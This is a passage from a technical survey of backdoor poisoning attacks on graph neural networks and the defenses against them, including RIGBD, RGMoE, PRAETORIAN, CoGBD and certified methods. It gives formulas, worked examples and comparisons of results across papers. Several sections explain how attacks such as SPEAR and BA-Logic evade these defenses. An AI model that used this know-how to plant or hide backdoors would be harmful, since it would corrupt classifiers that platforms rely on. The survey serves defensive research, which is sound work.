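s(i) = Σₖ KL(pᵢ, pᵢᵏ), where KL(p, q) = Σ_c p(c) × ln(p(c) / q(c)).

Here c runs over the labels, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two sets are equal and large when a label that was likely under p becomes unlikely under q.

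Suppose Ada's account is fake, but an attacker has attached a trigger to it and changed its training label to "genuine". On the full graph, the model gives "genuine" a probability of 95%. In a round that deletes the trigger's edge, the probability falls to 10%, which adds 1.99 to Ada's score. If a round deletes only ordinary edges, the probability might fall to 90%, which adds 0.02.

Deleting one edge at a time is simpler than deleting edges at random, but much slower. On OGB-arxiv it took 43 seconds, while ten rounds of random deletion took 0.09 seconds. Deleting one edge at a time also fails when two edges join the trigger to the victim, because each deletion leaves the other edge in place.

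### Choosing the suspects and retraining

RIGBD sorts the labelled nodes by score and takes the top node's label as the target label. It then moves down the list until it reaches two nodes in a row with other labels, and flags every node above that pair as possibly poisoned.

The defender therefore doesn't need to guess how many nodes are poisoned, but RIGBD unlearns the wrong label if the highest-scoring node is a clean one with a label other than the target. The rule could also stop too late on unbalanced data. Suppose 95% of a platform's clean accounts are genuine, "genuine" is the target label, and the clean accounts follow the poisoned ones in random order. On average, RIGBD would add more than 400 clean accounts to the suspects before reaching two fake ones in a row. The six main test graphs have at least three classes each, so they don't cover a two-class case like this one.

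The rule selects at least one node even when the graph has no poisoned nodes. But in tests on clean versions of the six graphs, RIGBD lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

The second GNN, f, learns to minimise

Σ over suspects of ln f(v, target) + Σ over other labelled nodes of the cross-entropy loss,

where f(v, target) is the probability that f gives node v the target label. Lowering that probability from 95% to 1% changes a suspect's term from −0.05 to −4.6. As in anti-backdoor learning, the term has no lower limit. But RIGBD adds up individual nodes instead of subtracting one group's average from another's, so a small group of suspects does not automatically carry as much weight as all the other nodes together.

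### Why the node's own features stay out of the score

During scoring, RIGBD uses a modified graph convolutional network. Each layer computes

H′ = σ(D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) H W),

where H holds the node vectors, A records the edges, D holds each node's number of connections, W holds the weights and σ is a nonlinear function. The ordinary version replaces A with A + I, which links every node to itself so that its own features count too.

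Including a node's own features in the average would make clean nodes look less stable. If Ada averages her own features with those of four contacts, hers make up a fifth of the average. After a round that deletes two of her edges, they make up a third. Her prediction may then change just because her own features count for more, even if no single contact matters much. When the average covers only her contacts, each contact's expected share stays the same.

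With two layers, the separation is only partial, because Ada's features reach Ben in the first layer and can return to her in the second layer. The second GNN, which makes the final predictions, can use a node's own features as usual.

If a node loses all its edges in some round, RIGBD restores them for that round. A poisoned node connected only to the trigger therefore always stays connected to it, so the score may miss that node.

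### What the theorems say about clean nodes

Zhang, Lin and colleagues support the scoring method with three theorems. The first two assume that the distribution of a node's features depends on its label, that the feature dimensions are independent of one another, and that no feature is larger than B in absolute value.

**Theorem 1.** For any β, randomly deleting edges does not change a clean node's expected output from one layer before the nonlinear function is applied. This is exact if the layer takes a plain average over the remaining neighbours, but only approximate with the square-root weights in the formula above, because the proof replaces each random number of connections with its expected value.

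**Theorem 2.** Let h be the output for a clean node in one round, d the number of edges it has left, M the number of features and ρ the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Then

P(‖h − E[h]‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2M × exp(−d t² / (2ρ²B²M)),

where E[h] is the expected output without deletion. The proof assumes that all nodes have the same number of neighbours. The bound shrinks as d grows, so nodes with many connections should be more stable.

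The bound is very loose for small neighbourhoods. An average Cora node has four neighbours and 1,443 features, and keeps about two of its neighbours in each round. For such a node, the right-hand side drops below one only when t exceeds about 107ρB, but the distance can never exceed 76ρB under the same assumptions, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

**Theorem 3.** If one edge joins the trigger to the victim, the expected number of rounds that delete it is Kβ, or ten at the default settings.

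None of this proves that a clean node will have a low score. Suppose Ben has two contacts, one who makes him look fake and one who makes him look genuine. His expected output can stay the same while his prediction flips whenever the edge to one of them is dropped. The first two theorems also cover only a single layer, while the score depends on the whole network's output.

The theorems guarantee even less for poisoned nodes. Theorem 3 is about the number of deleted edges and assumes that each deletion changes the prediction a lot, but no theorem proves that removing the trigger must change the prediction. The evidence for that comes from experiments. On Cora, poisoned nodes had an average score of 12.7, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for clean nodes with one to three neighbours. The gap was smaller on Wisconsin, a graph whose neighbouring nodes often have different labels, where the figures were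 6.1 and 0.6 to 1.9. RIGBD is therefore an empirical defense partly supported by theory, and it provides no certificate.

### One trigger edge, two, or more

If m edges join the trigger to Ada, a round deletes all of them with probability βᵐ. The chance that this happens at least once in K rounds is

1 − (1 − βᵐ)ᴷ.

The next table gives the results for β = 0.5.

| Edges from trigger to victim | Chance in one round | At least once in 5 rounds | At least once in 20 rounds | Expected times in 20 rounds |
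|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97% | over 99.99% | 10 |
| 2 | 25% | 76% | 99.7% | 5 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 49% | 93% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 15% | 47% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.02 |

(The rule that restores lost edges lowers these chances slightly. If Ada has four ordinary contacts, the chance of losing a single trigger edge in one round is 47% instead of 50%.)

With β = 0.1 and K = 2, the formula gives a 19% chance of deleting a single trigger edge at least once. Zhang, Lin and colleagues got a similar result in an experiment at those settings, finding 17.4% of the nodes that DPGBA had poisoned on OGB-arxiv. The share rose with K. It also rose with β up to 0.7, then fell slightly at β = 0.9, where only a tenth of the edges remain in each round. With β = 0.5, five rounds were enough to find most of the poisoned nodes.

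When DPGBA triggers were connected to the victim node by two edges, deleting edges one at a time no longer stopped the attack, but RIGBD still reduced its success rate to nearly zero.

Triggers with more edges should be harder to find. Running more rounds would not solve the problem, because the score is a sum and the scores of clean nodes would rise too. As a rough estimate, if a poisoned node's score is proportional to how often it loses the whole trigger, the average score of 12.7 on Cora would fall to about 0.8 with five edges and 0.4 with six, which is within the range of clean nodes. A higher β would help, since at β = 0.7 the chance of deleting all five edges at least once in 20 rounds rises from 47% to 97%. Larger triggers may also be easier to notice, because an account that suddenly gains six connections may attract attention on a graph where the average node has four.

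### Why deleting the suspects is not enough

Deleting the suspected nodes and retraining would not fully stop DPGBA, even if detection were perfect, because its triggers also work on a model trained without them (34.72% of the time on Cora, against 14.29% by chance).

The other objection is that detection is rarely perfect. When RIGBD found only 17.4% of the poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv and these were deleted, the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. Retraining with the loss above reduced the success rate to 1.86%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the triggers RIGBD misses resemble the ones it finds, so unlearning a few weakens the rest.

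*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a different detector. The detector found about 95% of the victims and 91% of the trigger nodes, but deleting them and retraining still left an average attack success rate of 66%.

RIGBD's retraining reduced DPGBA's success rate on Cora to 0.01%, far below the 34.72% on a model trained without triggers. The retrained model apparently treats the trigger as evidence against the target label instead of ignoring it. This protects against the original attack, but it could also let an attacker make a rival's genuine account look fake by attaching the trigger to it, a risk that attack success rates do not measure.

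### Results on six graphs

The main experiments used three-node triggers and poisoned between 40 nodes on Cora and 565 on OGB-arxiv. In the next table, each attack column gives the success rate without a defense and then with RIGBD. Clean accuracy follows the same order and is averaged over the three attacks, for models trained on poisoned data. The last two columns give the range over the three attacks.

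| Dataset | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | Clean accuracy | Poisoned nodes found | Suspects that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 99.0% / 0.00% | 98.8% / 0.01% | 97.7% / 0.01% | 83.1% / 84.6% | 91–100% | 94–100% |
| Citeseer | 100% / 0.34% | 100% / 0.00% | 100% / 0.33% | 74.2% / 73.9% | 93–97% | 99–100% |
| PubMed | 93.1% / 0.01% | 96.4% / 0.01% | 98.6% / 0.03% | 85.0% / 84.7% | 82–89% | 91–97% |
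| Physics | 96.4% / 0.32% | 100% / 0.12% | 100% / 0.21% | 93.6% / 95.5% | 86–97% | 92–99% |
| Flickr | 88.5% / 0.00% | 93.1% / 0.00% | 90.8% / 0.00% | 43.6% / 43.9% | 70–99% | 97–100% |
| OGB-arxiv | 75.3% / 0.01% | 98.8% / 0.01% | 95.6% / 0.00% | 65.1% / 65.7% | 85–96% | 90–96% |

RIGBD nearly eliminated all three attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues write that it always found more than 80% of the poisoned nodes, but their table shows 69.5% for GTA on Flickr. Even in that case, no attacks succeeded after retraining.

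The outlier detector that stops GTA and UGBA left DPGBA with a success rate above 90% on every graph. Random edge deletion also worked much less well when used for voting at test time, as the certified defenses do. Attacks still succeeded 21% to 58% of the time, and accuracy on Cora fell to 70–73%. Deleting edges to find poisoned training nodes avoids that loss of accuracy because the final model makes its predictions on the complete graph.

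RIGBD's results changed little with two other types of GNN, with one-node triggers, or with between 10 and 160 poisoned nodes on Cora. On three small graphs where neighbouring nodes often have different labels, it found 70% to 90% of the poisoned nodes and left attack success at 4% or less.

### Later tests disagree

Two later papers tested RIGBD against the same attacks with triggers of the same size. The table shows attack success under RIGBD, averaged over Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, the four graphs that all three papers used.

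| Source | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Pan and colleagues | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| Yang, Tang and colleagues | 69% | 47% | 80% |

Pan and colleagues broadly confirm the original result, but the results of Yang, Tang and colleagues contradict it. The highest success rate that Pan and colleagues report for these attacks is 13%.

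Yang, Tang and colleagues poisoned fewer nodes on the two smaller graphs, 10 on Cora and 40 on PubMed, but this does not explain why DPGBA succeeded more often in their test. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had also tested DPGBA with ten poisoned nodes on Cora, and they reported a success rate of 0.05%, compared with 75% in the later test. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, both teams poisoned the same number of nodes, and DPGBA still succeeded 86% and 61% of the time in the later test.

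Against UGBA on PubMed, RIGBD lowered clean accuracy from 82% to 78%, while attack success rose from 92% to 95%. This could happen if RIGBD had selected mostly clean nodes and unlearned their correct labels. One clean node at the top of the list, or two in a row near the top, would be enough to cause such a failure. This explanation would also fit the uneven results elsewhere, since RIGBD reduced UGBA's success rate to zero on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. It is only a guess, because the published results do not show which nodes RIGBD selected in these runs. Each of the three teams also developed its own defense, and the two later teams used RIGBD as a baseline.

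### Attacks that get past RIGBD

Pan and colleagues found that SPEAR, an attack that changes only node features, had a success rate against RIGBD of 62% on Cora, 90% on PubMed, 97% on OGB-arxiv and 99.99% on Flickr. Deleting edges around the poisoned nodes changed their predictions no more than it changed those of clean nodes, so RIGBD's score could not distinguish the two.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues deliberately left such attacks out, arguing that on a social network it is easier to create fake accounts and connect them to a victim than to edit the victim's attributes. That is reasonable when the victim's account belongs to someone else. But a fraudster who wants a fake account to pass as genuine usually controls that account and can edit its profile.

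In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, Liu and Li (2025) designed an attack that works even if the attacker does not know how the victim will train the model. They sample small subgraphs around nodes of the target class, keep the most representative ones and optimise them as triggers. They then attach to each attacked node the trigger that most resembles it.

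Without a defense, the new attack succeeded 92% to 96% of the time on four graphs. With RIGBD, it still succeeded 88% to 91% of the time. These figures are averages over several types of GNN and three ways of training them, including methods that first train without labels. RIGBD's retraining loss was designed for ordinary supervised training, so using it with other training methods may explain part of the failure. Older attacks also did better in these tests than in the original ones, with DPGBA succeeding 60% of the time on OGB-arxiv, but the new attack did much better than they did under the same conditions.

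**Triggers with correct labels.** Ordinary attacks are weaker when adapted to the clean-label setting, where the attacker does not change any labels, because a model can learn the class from the node's real neighbours and rely little on the trigger. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2027), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, designed the BA-Logic attack to overcome this.

BA-Logic first picks target-class nodes that are hard for a clean model to classify, since their real neighbours compete least with the trigger. It then trains a trigger generator on a stand-in model. For each node near the victim, it measures how strongly a small change in that node's features affects the score of the target label. The generator learns to make the trigger nodes' total effect exceed that of the clean nodes by a set margin.

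On OGB-arxiv, BA-Logic succeeded about 98% of the time without a defense and 93.23% with RIGBD. Three other clean-label attacks, including adapted versions of UGBA and DPGBA, had success rates of 0.01% to 0.19% under RIGBD. Dai also co-wrote the RIGBD paper, so a faulty setup is less likely to explain BA-Logic's high success rate against it.

It is unclear why BA-Logic survives RIGBD. Like the three attacks that RIGBD stopped, it uses victims that really belong to the target class. Their other neighbours may support the same label, so deleting the trigger's edge should change the prediction less, an effect that Yang, Tang and colleagues observed with their own detector. But BA-Logic also makes the model depend more heavily on the trigger and chooses victims whose other neighbours give weak support, both of which should make the prediction change more. Measuring the scores of BA-Logic's victims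 would show whether RIGBD fails to find them or finds them and fails to unlearn the trigger.

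## Mixture-of-experts training and two defenses from 2026

RIGBD relies on the change in a node's prediction when random deletion removes the trigger's edge. Three other defenses for node classification each use a different signal: disagreement among several models, the influence of trigger nodes on their surroundings, or features that do not fit a node's neighbourhood. All three nearly eliminate the standard attacks in their own tests, but only one team tested its defense against attackers who knew about it.

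### Many experts and a router

*Backdoor or Manipulation?* (Feng, Ma and Dai, 2025) replaces the single classifier with a mixture of experts, which are small GNNs. The largest version has 48 experts. Another GNN, the router, scores the experts for each node and combines the predictions of the top eight.

RGMoE grew out of an experiment with an ordinary mixture of experts, trained on OGB-arxiv after the dataset was poisoned with UGBA. About a fifth of the experts gave the target label to fewer than 20% of triggered nodes, but the router sent fewer than 20% of the attacked nodes to these experts. RGMoE therefore makes the experts differ more and then retrains the router.

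**Making the experts differ.** For each expert, RGMoE estimates how much information each neighbour contributes to a node's updated vector. The estimate is of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The estimates for all of a node's neighbours form a profile, and training adds the penalty

average over nodes and pairs of experts of max(0, cos(profile i, profile j) − m),

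where m is the similarity allowed without penalty. Suppose Ada's neighbours are Ben, Cleo and a trigger node. One expert has the profile (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) and another has (0.8, 0.3, 0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.26, so with m at 0.5 there is no penalty. A third expert with the profile (0.2, 0.1, 0.9) has a similarity of 0.99 to the first, which adds a penalty of 0.49. The trigger strongly affects the first and third experts, but the second relies mostly on Ben and may still label Ada correctly.

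The penalty does not force any expert to ignore the trigger. It also cannot separate experts on a node with only one neighbour, because each profile is then a single number.

RGMoE measures how much its experts disagree on a node by summing the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each expert's prediction from the average prediction. It flags nodes whose sum is more than one standard deviation above the mean. It then retrains only the router, using the average prediction as the label for flagged nodes and the given label for the others.

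Suppose three of four experts give "genuine" a probability of 90% for Ada's account and the fourth gives it 10%. The average is 70%, which still favours the attacker's label, so RGMoE can also multiply the probability of the originally predicted label by a factor below one. With a factor of 0.3, "genuine" falls to 41% after rescaling, and training pushes the router to give the fourth expert more weight. If the trigger fools all four experts, their predictions agree and RGMoE does not flag the node.

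### Backdoors and ordinary manipulation under RGMoE

The attacks used three-node triggers and poisoned 5% of the nodes, or 3% on OGB-arxiv. The next table averages the results over Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Each cell in it and in the two similar tables below gives the attack success rate and then clean accuracy for models trained on poisoned data.

| Attack | No defense | RIGBD | RGMoE |
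|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 98.9% / 67.3% | 13.5% / 68.0% | 1.4% / 69.2% |
| UGBA | 97.8% / 68.0% | 2.9% / 68.4% | 0.8% / 70.4% |
| DPGBA | 94.0% / 67.7% | 0.8% / 67.9% | 0.2% / 69.8% |

Most of RGMoE's advantage over RIGBD comes from the GTA attack on OGB-arxiv, which succeeded 49.8% of the time against RIGBD and 3.2% against RGMoE. In the other tests, the two defenses were within about four points of each other. Feng and colleagues do not report testing RGMoE against a backdoor attack designed to defeat it.

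Which component matters more depends on the attack. On OGB-arxiv, DPGBA succeeded 91% of the time without the diversity penalty but only 2% of the time when a random choice of experts replaced the trained router. GTA succeeded 18% of the time without the penalty and 79% of the time with randomly chosen experts. The penalty may have made most experts resistant to DPGBA but only a few resistant to GTA, so that the trained router was needed to select those few.

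RGMoE also needs many experts and careful tuning. With 12 experts, attack success exceeded 25% on three of the four graphs. On OGB-arxiv, stronger diversity penalties kept DPGBA's success rate below 20%, but only some settings brought it near zero. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure attack success, and so cannot identify those settings.

RGMoE is less effective against ordinary manipulation, in which the attacker changes the graph to lower overall accuracy. On OGB-arxiv, the PRBCD attack changed 10% of the edges and cut an ordinary GNN's accuracy from 64% to 35%. RGMoE reached 40%, and the best other defense reached 38%. On Flickr, RGMoE's accuracy was 50% under attack, while the ordinary GNN's fell to 38%. But the ordinary GNN reached only 44% on the clean graph, so part of RGMoE's advantage probably comes from being a better classifier. On Cora, RGMoE reached 65%, less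 than the 67% reached by SoftMedian, a GNN that limits the influence of unusual neighbours.

Feng and colleagues also tested TDGIA, an attack that injects nodes to lower accuracy. RGMoE raised accuracy under this attack from 59% to 63% on OGB-arxiv and from 70% to 81% on Cora. GNNGuard, an existing defense, did almost as well on Cora.

### The dilemma behind PRAETORIAN

PRAETORIAN, the defense in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, relies on the fact that a trigger needs enough influence to flip its victim's prediction. Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that the trigger should be detectable whether the attacker spreads this influence over many nodes, which then form a recognisable pattern, or concentrates it in a few, each of which then has a conspicuous effect.

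They split a trigger's total effect on the victim's label scores into two parts. External influence is the sum of the effects each trigger node would have alone. Internal correlation is the rest, which arises only when several trigger nodes are present. If two nodes would each raise the score for "genuine" by 1 alone but raise it by 5 together, external influence is 2 and internal correlation is 3. Since the two parts add up to the total, at least one must be half of it or more.

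This result is certain, but it does not show that trigger nodes stand out from clean ones, which may also have strong effects. The defender also cannot calculate the two parts without knowing the trigger, so PRAETORIAN uses two substitute scores:

- For internal correlation, it hides a node's features and uses a trained network to predict them from the surrounding graph. The score is 1 / (1 − cos(true features, predicted features))³. Nodes in a repeated trigger pattern should be unusually easy to predict.
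- For external influence, it hides a node's features and measures how much the label probabilities of its neighbours change.

On 1,000 triggers and matched clean subgraphs, the scores' rank correlation with the exact quantities was 0.66 for external influence and 0.61 for internal correlation.

PRAETORIAN adds the scores, giving more weight to the one that yields more suspects, and spreads the total along edges so that victims receive their triggers' scores. It then ranks the labelled nodes by score and cuts the list at the largest gap within the top 10%. A label counts as a possible target only if at least five nodes above the cut have it. The defender then searches around these nodes for the trigger.

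The final model trains on the graph without the suspects, while also unlearning them on the original graph. It minimises

Σ over remaining labelled nodes of the cross-entropy loss − Σ over suspected victims and trigger nodes of the loss for the target label.

On Cora, attack success averaged 62.4% across four attacks with deletion alone. Unlearning the victims cut it to 4.7%, and unlearning the trigger nodes as well cut it to 0.8%.

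The main tests used three-node triggers and poisoned 10 nodes on Cora, 40 on PubMed, 160 on Flickr and 565 on OGB-arxiv, which is 0.2% to 0.4% of each graph. The table again shows averages over the four graphs.

| Attack | No defense | RIGBD | PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 53.9% / 69.9% | 26.2% / 67.0% | 0.3% / 70.4% |
| GTA | 96.5% / 65.8% | 68.7% / 64.9% | 0.2% / 67.2% |
| UGBA | 96.2% / 67.5% | 47.0% / 66.2% | 1.2% / 68.8% |
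| DPGBA | 93.4% / 68.4% | 79.6% / 67.4% | 0.6% / 68.9% |

PRAETORIAN needs both scores. On OGB-arxiv, GTA succeeded 96% of the time against the internal correlation score alone, and DPGBA succeeded 93% of the time against the external influence score alone. False alarms were rare, averaging at most 3.2 flagged nodes per clean graph.

### Does the dilemma hold against informed attackers?

Yang, Tang and colleagues tested several attacks designed to evade PRAETORIAN:

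| Attack | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|
| DPGBA, attacker knows part of the defense | 72.3% | 3.0% |
| DPGBA, attacker runs the full defense while designing triggers | 98.1% | 0.0% |
| Weaker triggers in training than at test time | 85.3% | 0.0% |
| UGBA with several target labels | 96.0% | 2.2% |
| One-node UGBA triggers, correct labels, 10 victims | 92.2% | 6.8% |
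| One-node DPGBA triggers, correct labels, 10 victims | 53.7% | 18.1% |

The attacker with full knowledge also lowered the model's clean accuracy, which was only 72% before the defense and 68% after it. This attacker could optimise the triggers' features and internal edges, but each trigger had three nodes. Nobody combined full knowledge with one-node triggers and correct labels, the two changes that helped attackers most in the other tests.

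A single-node trigger has no internal correlation, and correct labels weaken its external influence in the training graph. The argument about influence applies to triggers that flip a prediction, as they must at test time. A training victim that already belongs to the target class needs no flipping, so its trigger can have little visible effect in the graph the defender inspects. PRAETORIAN found only 28% of the victims in the last row of the table. With 40 victims, it found 61%, and the attack success rate fell to 0.4%. Even the 18.1% success rate is not far above the 14.3% expected from random guessing among Cora's seven classes.

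Another attack reached success rates of 80% or more on Cora despite PRAETORIAN. It added noise with 30 times the normal variation to the trigger nodes' features, and used large triggers or many victims. At the upper end of the tested range, 160 victims with 100 trigger nodes each would add 16,000 nodes to a graph of 2,708. Such an attack is conspicuous, as the dilemma implies. Yang, Tang and colleagues suggest checking for nodes with too many connections, but they did not test this.

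The five-node minimum creates another possible gap. Raising it to 11 on Cora, just above the number of victims, increased average attack success from 0.4% to 46%. An attack that needed only four victims would probably escape the default setting too, although the experiments included none with fewer than ten. They also did not include SPEAR, which changes only features, or BA-Logic, the clean-label attack that got past RIGBD.

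### Features that do not fit the neighbourhood

In many graphs, connected nodes tend to have similar features, which is called homophily. CoGBD, the defense by Pan and colleagues, uses homophily to find both attached triggers and triggers hidden in a victim node's own features. It measures a node's feature-based homophily as the similarity between the node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. The next table gives average cosine similarities on OGB-arxiv.

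| Attack | Clean nodes | Victims | Trigger nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.83 | 0.58 | −0.10 |
| UGBA | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| DPGBA | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| SPEAR | 0.81 | 0.09 | none |

The gap is not always this clear. On Flickr, SPEAR's victims averaged 0.31 and clean nodes 0.32.

Pan and colleagues present a theorem that any effective backdoor lowers the average homophily of its victims below that of clean nodes, but they assume most of this in the proof. For attached triggers, they assume that the attack reduces the victim's similarity to its neighbours. For feature triggers, they assume that features indicating the target label clash with the victim's neighbourhood, and that the attacker has no reason to add other features that fit. An attacker who knows about CoGBD would have such a reason. If the labels are correct, features typical of the target class might fit the neighbourhood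 anyway.

In practice, CoGBD trains a network to reconstruct each node's features x and its neighbourhood's combined features m. If x̂ and m̂ are the reconstructions, the node's error is

e = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖m − m̂‖² + β‖x − m̂‖².

The last term is large when a node does not resemble its reconstructed neighbourhood. By default, the defender flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It treats flagged nodes without labels as suspected trigger nodes and deletes their edges, and it treats flagged nodes with labels as suspected victims.

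PRAETORIAN flags nodes that are unusually easy to predict, while CoGBD flags nodes that are hard to reconstruct. A trigger node can be both if it follows a repeated pattern but differs from its neighbours. Larger triggers may be harder for CoGBD to find because their nodes surround one another. As DPGBA's triggers on OGB-arxiv grew from one node to five, the share of trigger nodes CoGBD found fell from 100% to 18%, but the share of victims it found rose from 62% to 94%. Attack success stayed near zero.

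### How homophily enters training

CoGBD converts each error into a suspicion score s between zero and one, then minimises

Σ over labelled nodes of (1 − s)ᵃ × loss − λ × Σ over suspected victims of sᵇ × loss,

where loss is the cross-entropy for the given label, a and b are fixed exponents, and λ sets the strength of unlearning. The weights matter because most suspects can be clean. On OGB-arxiv, 3% of the training graph is about 4,000 nodes, while SPEAR poisoned 565, so at least six in seven flagged nodes were clean.

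The minus sign in the printed formula for s is probably a misprint. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula gives a node whose error is two standard deviations above the mean a score of 0.02, which would almost exempt it from unlearning. Without the minus sign, the score is 0.98, which matches the explanation in the paper's text.

The tests poisoned 40 nodes on Cora, 160 each on PubMed and Flickr, and 565 on OGB-arxiv, or 0.2% to 1.5% of each graph's nodes. Attached triggers had three nodes, and SPEAR changed about 2% of a victim's features, and always at least five.

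| Attack | No defense | RIGBD | CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 97.5% / 69.5% | 3.0% / 69.1% | 0.2% / 69.8% |
| UGBA | 99.3% / 69.1% | 6.2% / 69.9% | 1.0% / 69.6% |
| DPGBA | 98.1% / 68.8% | 6.0% / 68.7% | under 0.1% / 69.8% |
| SPEAR | 96.7% / 70.1% | 87.2% / 69.9% | 1.8% / 69.8% |

The large difference is for SPEAR, which RIGBD barely affects. Deleting edges was enough to stop UGBA on OGB-arxiv. When CoGBD flagged only 1% of the nodes, it found all the trigger nodes and none of the victims, and the attack never succeeded. In one case, flagging 10% raised GTA's success rate to 24%.

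With a different type of GNN on Flickr, CoGBD had an attack success rate of zero and a clean accuracy of exactly 40.35% under all four attacks. A model that gave every node the same non-target label would also produce this pattern, so these results are less informative than they look.

Pan and colleagues call CoGBD universal, but they tested neither clean-label attacks nor attackers who knew the defense.

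### One attack, one graph, four answers

All three papers, and the original RIGBD paper, tested GTA with three-node triggers on OGB-arxiv. The table compares the attack success rates.

| Source | Poisoned nodes | No defense | RIGBD | New defense in that paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | 565 | 75.3% | 0.01% | RIGBD itself |
| Feng and colleagues | 3%, or about 5,080 | 95.8% | 49.8% | 3.2% |
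| Yang, Tang and colleagues | 565 | 93.7% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Pan and colleagues | 565 | 92.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The scores in the last column are not directly comparable because the three new defenses were tested under different conditions. RGMoE has the weakest score, but it faced about nine times as many poisoned nodes, in a test where RIGBD stopped only about half of the attacks. PRAETORIAN and CoGBD have the same score, but RIGBD stopped none of the attacks in one of their tests and all of them in the other.

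The number of poisoned nodes cannot explain the last two rows. Yang, Tang and colleagues attribute their poor RIGBD results to its sensitivity to attack strength. In one UGBA test, the attack success rate against RIGBD rose from 0.4% to 92.4% when they reduced the victims from 40 to 10 and lowered a pruning threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. They changed both settings together, so the test does not show which one mattered. They also blame triggers joined to the victim by several edges, but RIGBD also failed on Cora against their DPGBA triggers, which used only one such edge.

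Outlier detection, another baseline, only deletes suspicious nodes or their edges. It stopped GTA on OGB-arxiv completely in both papers, but clean accuracy was 67% in Pan and colleagues' test and 39% in Yang, Tang and colleagues'. This gap also suggests differences in implementation or tuning.

Comparisons within a paper are more reliable because all the defenses face the same attack, but they still depend on how well each team ran the competing defenses. None of the three teams tested the other two teams' new defenses.

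## How large a trigger each certificate covers and what it costs in accuracy

The results in the last three sections have no guarantee, and some changed when another team ran the test. Certificates avoid that problem, and the next table compares the certificates for graph classification at their published settings.

| Defense | Promise | Guarantee | Largest change covered | Largest trigger | Accuracy without / with defense | Models, votes |
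|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsampling (Zhang and colleagues) | test-time | 99.9% | 5 pairs | 3 nodes | Twitter, 0.71 / 0.71 | 1, 100 |
| Random node samples (GraphProt) | test-time | 99.9% | edges and features of 3 nodes | 3 nodes | 3 to 5 points lower on average | 1, 1,000 |
| Edge division (Xia and colleagues) | test-time | certain | 15 edges | 6 nodes | up to 3% lower on six datasets, up to 15% on two | 1, 30 |
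| Edge and feature division (Yuxin Yang and colleagues) | test-time | certain | 15 edges or nodes' features | 5 nodes | BITCOIN, 0.73 / 0.44 certified at 13 changes | 1, 30 |
| Node division (Li and Wang) | test-time | certain | 15 edges, nodes or nodes' features | 15 nodes | MUTAG, 0.71 / 0.65 | 1, 30 |
| PGNNCert (Jiate Li and colleagues) | training-time | certain | 30 changes over all training graphs | 5 nodes in 3 training graphs | MUTAG, 0.71 / 0.64 | 60, 60 |
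| Random noise (Kato and colleagues) | joint | 95% for the whole test set | 10 pairs in the test graph and in each of 5 training graphs | 5 nodes | MUTAG, 0.55 certified at this size | 1,000, 1,000 |

The limits for the voting schemes are best cases, in which all votes agree and the predicted label wins ties. All the triggers use existing nodes, and the limits in the last two rows apply when the attacker does not change any training labels. The 15-node limit for node division is calculated from the number of subgraphs a trigger can reach. Under Li and Wang's own theorem, which is based on the total number of changed edges, the limit would be six nodes.

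Only node division covers triggers of more than six nodes. The default triggers that Zhang and colleagues use on Twitter and COLLAB are more than twice that size.

The last two methods also need much more computation, because they train many models instead of one. Jiate Li and colleagues call this PGNNCert's main limitation for large GNNs, although the defender can train the models in parallel.

### What a 13-node trigger would require

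An average Twitter graph has 63 nodes, 1,953 node pairs and about 1,021 edges. The default trigger can change 78 of the pairs. The figures below are calculations rather than experimental results and assume unanimous votes.

With random subsampling, a subsample has to miss all 78 pairs more than half the time. If it keeps 16 pairs, the chance of missing them is

C(1875, 16) / C(1953, 16) = 0.52.

Keeping 17 pairs lowers the chance to just below 0.50, so the defender can keep at most 16. That is 0.8% of the graph instead of the default 10%, and about eight of those pairs are edges. The leading label then needs more than 98% of all possible votes, and establishing that with 99.9% confidence takes about 350 unanimous votes.

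A base classifier is unlikely to be so consistent. Suppose it distinguishes fake accounts from genuine ones by the density of their networks. A 16-pair sample contains 6.4 edges on average if 40% of the network's pairs are connected, and 9.6 if 60% are. The count typically varies by about two edges between samples, so many samples from the two networks would look alike.

Edge division needs 157 subgraphs, one more than twice the number of changed pairs. Each contains 6.5 edges on average, scattered among 63 accounts.

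Under node division, the trigger can reach at most 13 subgraphs, so 27 subgraphs are enough, because the 14 unaffected votes would still outnumber the other 13. Each subgraph holds 2.3 accounts on average. About 38 of the 1,021 edges (one in 27) survive, an average of 1.4 per subgraph.

If the trigger rewires edges without editing features, it can change at most six subgraphs, so 13 subgraphs are enough. This version suits the Twitter data because the defender recalculates the data's only feature within each subgraph.

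GraphProt's random samples could contain at most two accounts, because the chance that every draw misses the trigger is (50/63)² = 0.63 with two draws but 0.4999 with three, just below the required 0.5.

| Method | Votes needed | Accounts per vote | Edges per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsampling | about 350 | 63 | 8 |
| Edge division | 157 | 63 | 6.5 |
| Node division, trigger changes edges only | 13 | 4.8 | 6 |
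| Node division, trigger also edits features | 27 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Random node samples | about 50 | 2 | 0.5 |

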